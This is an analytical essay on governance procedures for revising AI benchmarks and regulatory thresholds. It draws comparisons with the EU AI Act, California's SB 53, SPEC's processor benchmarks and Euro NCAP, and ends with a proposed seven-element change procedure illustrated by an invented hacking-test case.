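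Benchmarks could eventually help determine which models the Act covers, since they measure ability more directly than computing power does. The Act's introductory text says that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Commission's research centre has published an outside study of the question, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025). But a delegated act that named a benchmark would need to specify a version, or the benchmark's owner could change which models the law covers by updating it.

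### When standards arrive late

For high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the EU relies on *harmonised standards*, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the AI Act requirements it covers, but only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

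A standards committee can agree on a new edition at any time, but the edition has this legal effect only once the Commission publishes a reference to it. A member state or the European Parliament can also formally object that a standard falls short of the law. The reference is still to a specific dated edition, but the Commission can update it without new legislation.

So far, standards bodies have affected the AI Act mainly by delivering standards late. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and its preamble cites the delayed standards as one reason compliance was more burdensome than expected. The amendment postponed the rules for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The original dates were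 August 2026 and August 2027. The standards bodies had no power to postpone the law, but legislators were reluctant to enforce requirements before companies had a standard to follow.

### Laws that let companies make the changes

Some rules let companies write their own safety frameworks but regulate how they revise them. Developers can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. As Zhu explains, signatories must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months. For each update, they must record in a changelog how and why the framework changed, and provide the update to the Commission's AI Office within five business days.

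Signatories have to inform the AI Office when they change their frameworks, but they don't need its permission. The Office receives every version, so it could compare the texts and challenge a misleading changelog. Since 2 August 2026 it can also enforce the Act's requirement that developers of the most advanced models address serious risks, regardless of what is in their frameworks. A greater worry is whether it has enough staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit for evaluating models had 36 staff. By comparison, Anthropic alone has six METR evaluators working in its offices.

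California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is similar but relies more on the public. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so it can apply a weaker rule for up to a month before outsiders hear of it. The law also doesn't define "material". In Zhu's sample, companies failed to clearly identify 60% of changes before the law took effect and 67% afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect.

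SB 53 also has a procedure for updating its definitions. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Only the legislature can make those changes, by amending the law, so California is more certain than the EU to review its threshold regularly but would find it harder to change.

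New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, a first among the states according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

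An audit could reveal that a company is breaking its own rules, but it may miss a rule the company has dropped. Zhu warns that an auditor who uses only the current framework accepts every earlier, unannounced change as part of the baseline.

### What Congress might allow

Three major proposals in the US Congress would go further, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much the regulator could demand:

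- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The MONITOR Act would make the criteria for approval a legal threshold, so the power to revise them would matter as much as the power to block a model. If the regulator named a test in its regulations, the federal ban on open-ended references would presumably apply, and the regulator would have to amend the regulations for each new version of the test. It could avoid this by judging models case by case, but developers would then find it harder to predict what would pass.

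The draft SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside companies, where they could more easily notice that a test had become outdated. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 131 days, it would grow about 18-fold in that time, so any test written into the law at the outset could be obsolete before anyone used it.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. Anthropic had circulated a different bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This is a high threshold, proposed by a company that would be subject to it. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different provision, one that would have overridden some state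 laws.

### Speed, expertise, accountability and lobbying

| Arrangement | Speed of a change | Expertise behind it | Who can be held to account | Main opening for lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated reference in a US federal regulation | Slow, because each version needs a new rule | The standard's authors, checked by the agency | The agency, which usually takes public comments | The standards committee and then the agency |
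| Open-ended reference | Immediate | The standard's authors | Nobody in government, unless the law adds a review | The private body that edits the standard |
| EU delegated act | Up to six months for objections, after drafting | The Commission and national experts | The Commission, with a veto for Parliament and the Council | National governments protecting local firms |
| EU harmonised standard | Slow so far | Standards committees | The Commission, which publishes the reference | The committees, where companies can take part |
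| California's definitions | A yearly review, then a new law | The Department of Technology | Elected legislators | The legislature |
| Company framework under SB 53 or the EU Code | As fast as the company likes | The company's own staff | The company, mostly after the change | None needed, because the company writes the text |

The fastest arrangements in the table let a private body change the rule by itself. That may be acceptable for repairing faulty test items, where delay helps nobody and outsiders can check the repair. It is much harder to defend for a threshold that determines whether a company may sell a product, particularly if the company sets that threshold.

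Slower procedures still allow lobbying and may reward it. A developer that benefits from an outdated threshold only has to prevent a decision, which is easier than winning one. The EU's figure of 10²⁵ has lasted despite widespread agreement that it is outdated, though its critics want different things. A duty to review the threshold by a fixed date, as in California, at least forces officials to explain publicly why they would keep it.

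*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a compromise modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American nonprofit that oversees companies' financial auditors. A similar body for AI would write standards for safety auditors and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, but the government would have final approval of the standards. Experts could then draft a new version quickly but could not make it law themselves. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already evaluate models and might become accredited auditors. These organisations would have useful knowledge but also a commercial interest in the standards. Government approval would help guard against that interest but would bring back some of the delay, especially if the agency had too few people who understood the tests.

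## What procedure for changing a test guards against both gaming and staleness?

A good procedure makes it easy to repair a faulty or outdated test and hard to change one to get a particular result. AI benchmarks are too young to show which procedures last, but the owners of tests for computer processors and cars have dealt with both problems for decades.

### SPEC lets competitors write the test

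The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a nonprofit founded in 1988. Its processor benchmark times computers on real programs, such as a chess engine and the Python interpreter, and manufacturers quote the results in their marketing. The committee behind it includes AMD, Arm, Intel and Nvidia (SPEC, 2026), so competitors decide together how to measure their own products.

Under the procedure that SPEC (2024) follows, no single company can push a new benchmark through:

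1. The committee that built it sends a trial version to all members, who have four weeks to comment.
2. The committee votes on whether to recommend it.
3. A steering committee, which the members elect, considers the comments and votes. Approval takes more than two thirds of the votes for and against, and a company has one vote however many subsidiaries it owns.
4. The board of directors gives final approval.

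Small repairs can skip most of this, but only if no committee member thinks they could affect scores. If even one member disagrees, the change goes to the steering committee. This caution makes sense because small effects add up. Five changes that each raise scores by 1% raise them by 5.1% together, although each is smaller than the 1.75% that SPEC allowed for ordinary variation between runs on an earlier suite. SPEC warns that after enough small changes it may have to rename the measure and declare that new results can't be compared with old ones.

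Rival companies also help enforce the rules. SPEC's processor benchmark has no independent auditor, but members review one another's results before SPEC publishes them. The main reviewer should not come from a company whose technology affected the result. If a company publishes a score elsewhere, any member can demand the full details within ten working days. A company that loses a ruling on a result it submitted can appeal to the steering committee and then to the board.

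SPEC also bans "benchmark specials", which are optimisations that help with the test and little else. Its rules for the 2026 suite start with two objective checks:

- An optimisation is a special if it recognises the benchmark by name, contains part of its code, or depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark.
- It is not a special if it makes at least one independently written, real-world program more than 1.75% faster, comparing the median of ten runs with and without it.

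If an optimisation meets both descriptions or neither, the committee must use its judgement. An equivalent rule for AI might let a developer train for a coding benchmark only if the training also helped on independently written tasks. That would be harder to enforce, because SPEC's members can switch an optimisation off and measure again, while testing a model without some of its training data usually means repeating expensive work.

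In the best-known dispute over specials, SPEC ruled that Intel's compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, sped up one test program through an optimization based on advance knowledge of that program. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that more than 2,600 results now carry a disclaimer. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* estimates that the optimization raised overall scores by less than 10%. That is plausible because SPEC combines the programs' results with a geometric mean, so doubling the speed of one program in a suite of ten raises the overall score by only about 7% (2^(1/10) ≈ 1.072).

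SPEC ruled against one of its most powerful members, but it was slow. According to ServeTheHome, the notes appeared only after Intel had released a newer compiler without the optimisation, and the writer suspected that SPEC had known for some time. By the time the notes appeared, buyers could have spent a year or more comparing inflated scores. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* traces the finding to an internal SPEC audit. SPEC left the old results online with the note attached.

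### How SPEC retires a test

SPEC released its 2026 processor suite in May, nine years after the previous one. One reason for the long gap is that replacing a suite is disruptive. By April 2026, SPEC (2026) had published more than 51,000 results from the 2017 suite, and none can be converted into results on the new one.

SPEC carried out the changeover in stages it had announced in advance. For the first three months, companies could submit results from the old suite alone. For the next three, they had to submit results from the new suite as well. After six months, SPEC would stop accepting results from the old suite, which it planned to retire in November. Companies can keep using the old suite but must disclose its retirement when they publish new results from it.

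During the period of paired results, a company can't choose whichever suite makes its product look better. The paired results also provide the overlapping data needed to link the two suites, but SPEC offers no conversion formula because a machine that does well on one may do less well on the other.

MLCommons runs MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software. Here too, working groups decide on changes, and each result belongs to a numbered round.

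### Euro NCAP changes its tests every three years

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe up to five stars for safety, keeps all its test rules unchanged for three years at a time. It published its goals for the period up to 2030 in November 2022, introduced new tests in January 2026 and is already preparing the 2029 tests, as *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* explains. Carmakers therefore have years to prepare and can't easily get a rule changed just before a launch.

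Ratings also expire. Under Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025), a rating lasts for the rest of the current three-year period and the two periods after it. A rating from January 2026 lasts nine years and one from December 2028 lasts six, because both expire at the end of 2034. Each rating is dated, so a buyer can tell that five-star ratings from 2026 and 2032 came from different tests.

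Euro NCAP decides the ratings, but carmakers supply some of the evidence. If a car comes in several versions, the manufacturer can often use its own test data to show that the rating applies to all of them, though Euro NCAP requires official tests for some large differences, such as a change from petrol to electric power. Euro NCAP also checks every year that a car's hardware and software still match the rating, and can suspend the rating if the manufacturer won't confirm this. AI leaderboards could use the same check, because a company can change a model without changing its name.

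Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Specification, Sponsorship, Testing and Retesting Protocol* distinguishes between updating a result and correcting one. If a carmaker improves a car, Euro NCAP can reassess it under the current rules, and the new rating appears beside the old one. If part of the original test was invalid, a retest replaces the result.

Three years between updates would be far too long for most AI tests. If the time horizon that METR measures kept doubling every 131 days, it would grow about 330-fold in three years but only 2.6-fold in six months. An AI benchmark could have fixed update dates, as Euro NCAP does, but set them no more than six months apart.

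### What researchers and standards bodies propose for AI

San Joaquin and colleagues offer the most complete procedure for retiring an AI benchmark. They list familiar reasons for retirement, such as saturation and contamination, and add a skewed mix of answers and a task that no longer matters. Leaked questions or a skewed mix of answers may need only a partial retirement, in which the owner repairs or removes some items. If the task or the assumptions behind it are obsolete, the owner usually has to retire the whole benchmark.

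The benchmark's owner first assesses the problem, then publishes a report with the evidence, a timetable, a replacement if there is one, and advice on how to interpret old scores. Finally, the owner posts a notice where people found the original benchmark. An outside body that retires a benchmark in the owner's place should offer an appeal with a named contact, a deadline and the option of a partial retirement.

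San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no numerical limits and compare their criteria to case law. This flexibility helps with unforeseen problems, but it lets an owner decide how many errors are too many after seeing whose scores would change. An owner who adopts the procedure should therefore set numerical limits in advance, for example by requiring a full review if more than 5% of a random sample of answers are wrong.

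A replacement can also fail quickly. In their sample report, a hypothetical governance body announces in May 2025 that it will partially retire SWE-bench from November, and recommends SWE-bench Verified instead. OpenAI abandoned Verified in February 2026.

Retiring a benchmark only works if people hear about it. The Evaluation Cards of Reuel and colleagues have a field for whether a benchmark is maintained, retired or superseded, but filling it in is voluntary, and the card omits the field if it is blank. Benchmark owners are unlikely to fill it in reliably, since the median benchmark had published only 10.7% of the information the cards ask for. Showing "unknown" instead would at least warn readers that nobody may be maintaining the test.

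Official guidance covers running tests more than changing them. In January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduced a draft, AI 800-2, with comments open until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version. The draft's three sections cover choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. A July guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how evaluators should build their own tests.

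The NIST draft is still useful for spotting an outdated test. According to Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, it asks evaluators to define their objectives before selecting benchmarks that meet them. An evaluator who has written down the objective can tell when a test no longer fits it. Princeton's researchers wanted NIST to make reliability an objective as well as accuracy. NIST did not plan to publish the comments it received, so outsiders may struggle to tell which ones it acted on.

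The most precise rule for changes comes from Bousetouane (2026), in *EIO-Agents*. EIO is a specification for recording what the evidence from an AI agent's evaluation proves. A change to the meaning of any of its terms or rules has to go through these steps:

1. Somebody proposes it, naming everything it affects.
2. The public has at least 14 days to comment.
3. Developers implement it and regenerate the reference records.
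4. The maintainers approve it and issue a new release.

Every file in a release has a *digest*, a short code computed from its contents. Editing even one character changes the digest, so nobody can secretly alter a published version. The weak point is that ProofAgent.ai, which maintains EIO and also makes an evaluation tool, can for now approve its own proposals over any objection. Bousetouane, who works for the company, says EIO is designed to move to shared governance.

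### Seven elements of a change procedure

These rules and proposals have several elements in common, and each guards against a different failure.

| Element | Failure it prevents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers fixed in advance | The owner looks for faults only after a disappointing score, or ignores them after a good one | DeepFact's experts must re-audit once updates change 5% of the verdicts |
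| Different people propose and approve | Somebody approves a change that helps their own product | SPEC's steering committee and board |
| Changes only on set dates | A company gets the test changed just before a launch | Euro NCAP's three-year periods |
| Old and new versions run side by side | People mistake an easier test for a better system | SPEC's three months of paired results |
| An archive of old versions | Nobody can check or reproduce an old score | SPEC's retired results stay online |
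| A list of every change | The owner weakens the test without telling anyone | EIO proposals name everything they affect |
| An emergency route | A known danger goes untested until the next set date | San Joaquin and colleagues let a safety institute retire a test first and hear the appeal afterwards |

No organisation here has a strong version of all seven elements. SPEC's board can override earlier votes for urgent reasons, but the examples it gives are mostly legal, such as copyright infringement. EIO's published process has no emergency route. Automated systems can also use some of these elements. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, for example, replaces graders only at checkpoints.

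### A blind spot two weeks before a release

An invented case shows how the elements could work together. An independent institute owns a test of 200 hacking tasks and revises it every January and July. A developer has promised to add stronger protections to any model that solves more than 20% of the tasks. Its new model solves 30, or 15%, and is due for release in two weeks.

A researcher at a rival company then reports that a freely available tool helps an older model break into one computer and use it to attack others on the same network, but every task in the test involves a single computer. The rival would benefit from a delay, but the report may still be right.

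| Day | What happens | Element |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The institute checks the report against its emergency rule, which requires two evaluators with no stake in the result to reproduce a serious danger that no task covers | Trigger fixed in advance |
| 3 | Both evaluators reproduce the attack with the older model. Nobody has tried it with the new one | Emergency route |
| 4 | Three outside experts approve a supplement of 20 network tasks. They set its limit at four successes before anyone sees a result | Different people propose and approve |
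| 9 | The institute's staff finish the tasks, and a second team checks that each can be solved and marked correctly | – |
| 10 | The institute freezes the supplement and publishes its digest and a description, but not the tasks | Archive, list of changes |
| 12 | The evaluators run the original test and the supplement on the new model and on rivals' current models | Old and new versions side by side |
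| 13 | The new model has solved nine of the 20 network tasks, so the developer must add the stronger protections or postpone the release | – |

The separate limit is essential because the old tasks would otherwise have hidden the danger that the new ones were meant to reveal. If the institute had pooled the 20 new tasks with the other 200, the model would have solved 39 of 220, or 17.7%, and passed.

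The developer can appeal, but the protections stay in place during the appeal. The developer might show that three of the network tasks contained a password left in plain view by accident, and that the model solved all three by reading it. Without those tasks the result would be six out of 17, or 35%, still well above 20%.

A good result would have been less conclusive, because a model that failed all 20 tasks could still have a true success rate as high as 14% on tasks like these (at 95% confidence). A cautious panel might therefore allow only a limited release until the institute had written more tasks.

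The supplement lapses at the next set date unless the institute has adopted it through the normal procedure, which includes public comments and a new version of the whole test. That procedure could not have dealt with the blind spot in time, because EIO's comment period alone would have taken the full two weeks before the release.

The arrangement works only if the developer has already committed, in its safety framework, to counting emergency supplements. If the framework refers only to the 200-task version, the developer can truthfully say that the model passed, even if it failed a supplement. The developer could still rewrite the framework, so an outside body would also need some power over changes to it.

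### Where the elements conflict

An emergency route can undermine the set dates if it is easy to use, because companies and their rivals will call every complaint an emergency. One safeguard is to let emergency changes only tighten a test, so that a developer can't use them to escape a limit. An unfairly strict test may then stay in force for months, which hurts the developer but is easier to undo than a dangerous release.

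When a test changes on set dates, a developer that dislikes the July version can rush to have its model tested in June. Similarly, under Euro NCAP's rules, a car tested in the last month of a three-year period keeps its rating for another six years. To prevent this, AI test results from an old version could expire a few months after the new one takes effect. Models already on sale would then need retesting, so they would have to meet the same standard as new ones.

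Fixed triggers can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of. The institute in the example avoids this problem because its rule describes the evidence it needs, not the kind of attack. Error limits are easier to game. If a benchmark has to close once 5% of its answers prove wrong, a company that does badly on it will keep looking for mistakes, and an owner who wants to keep it open will avoid looking. An outside audit of randomly chosen items reduces both temptations.

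How much notice to give of a change to a test depends on what the notice reveals. A carmaker that spends three years preparing for a tougher crash test will probably build a safer car, but an AI developer that sees the test questions three years ahead can just train on the answers. The owner of an AI benchmark should therefore announce early which abilities the next version will cover, while keeping the questions secret.

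Secrecy also conflicts with the archive and the list of changes. Attackers could learn from a detailed list of new hacking tasks, and a public archive would leak items that the owner wants to reuse. The owner can give the full versions to an independent custodian and publish only a summary and the digests. Outsiders then have to trust the custodian's account of the tasks, although they could later use the digests to confirm that nobody had changed the full versions.

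### Cost, delay and capture by incumbents

SPEC's procedure takes a lot of work. SPEC recommends that each voting member of a committee contribute at least 48 hours a month. For the 11 companies it names on the processor committee, this comes to 528 hours a month, or more than three full-time jobs. A company with a seat on the steering committee has to commit at least one full-time engineer to SPEC's work.

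These requirements keep out members who want a vote without helping, but they also favour large companies. Universities and other nonprofits can join at a discount and vote in committees if they do the work, but they need full membership to vote in steering committee elections. Customers who rely on the scores have no vote unless they join.

The two-thirds rule prevents a narrow majority from rewriting the test to suit itself, but it also makes it easier to keep an outdated one. If all 11 companies voted under this rule, a change would need eight votes, so any four could block it. The worst result for a speed test is probably a misleading comparison, but with a test of dangerous abilities, four developers could block a fix for a known blind spot because it would delay all their products.

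Developers should therefore be able to propose changes to AI safety tests, supply evidence and appeal, but not vote on the result. Excluding them from the vote would lose some expertise, because they know most about their own models and often have the best evidence of faults. A panel can still ask for that evidence, and people with no model in the test can check it. Panel members also need to serve fixed terms and publicly declare their interests, since some may hope to work for the companies later.

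A small university team lacks the resources for panels, custodians and three months of double testing. Li and colleagues interviewed five safety-benchmark developers, and only one made regular updates. A long procedure might lead that one to stop. The quickest parts to adopt are a version number, an archive and a list of changes, which take a few hours per revision. San Joaquin and colleagues also recommend naming a contact and writing a retirement plan when the benchmark is first released. If the team expects to move on to other work, the most useful part of that plan may be an expiry date, after which nobody should rely on the scores unless someone has rechecked the test.
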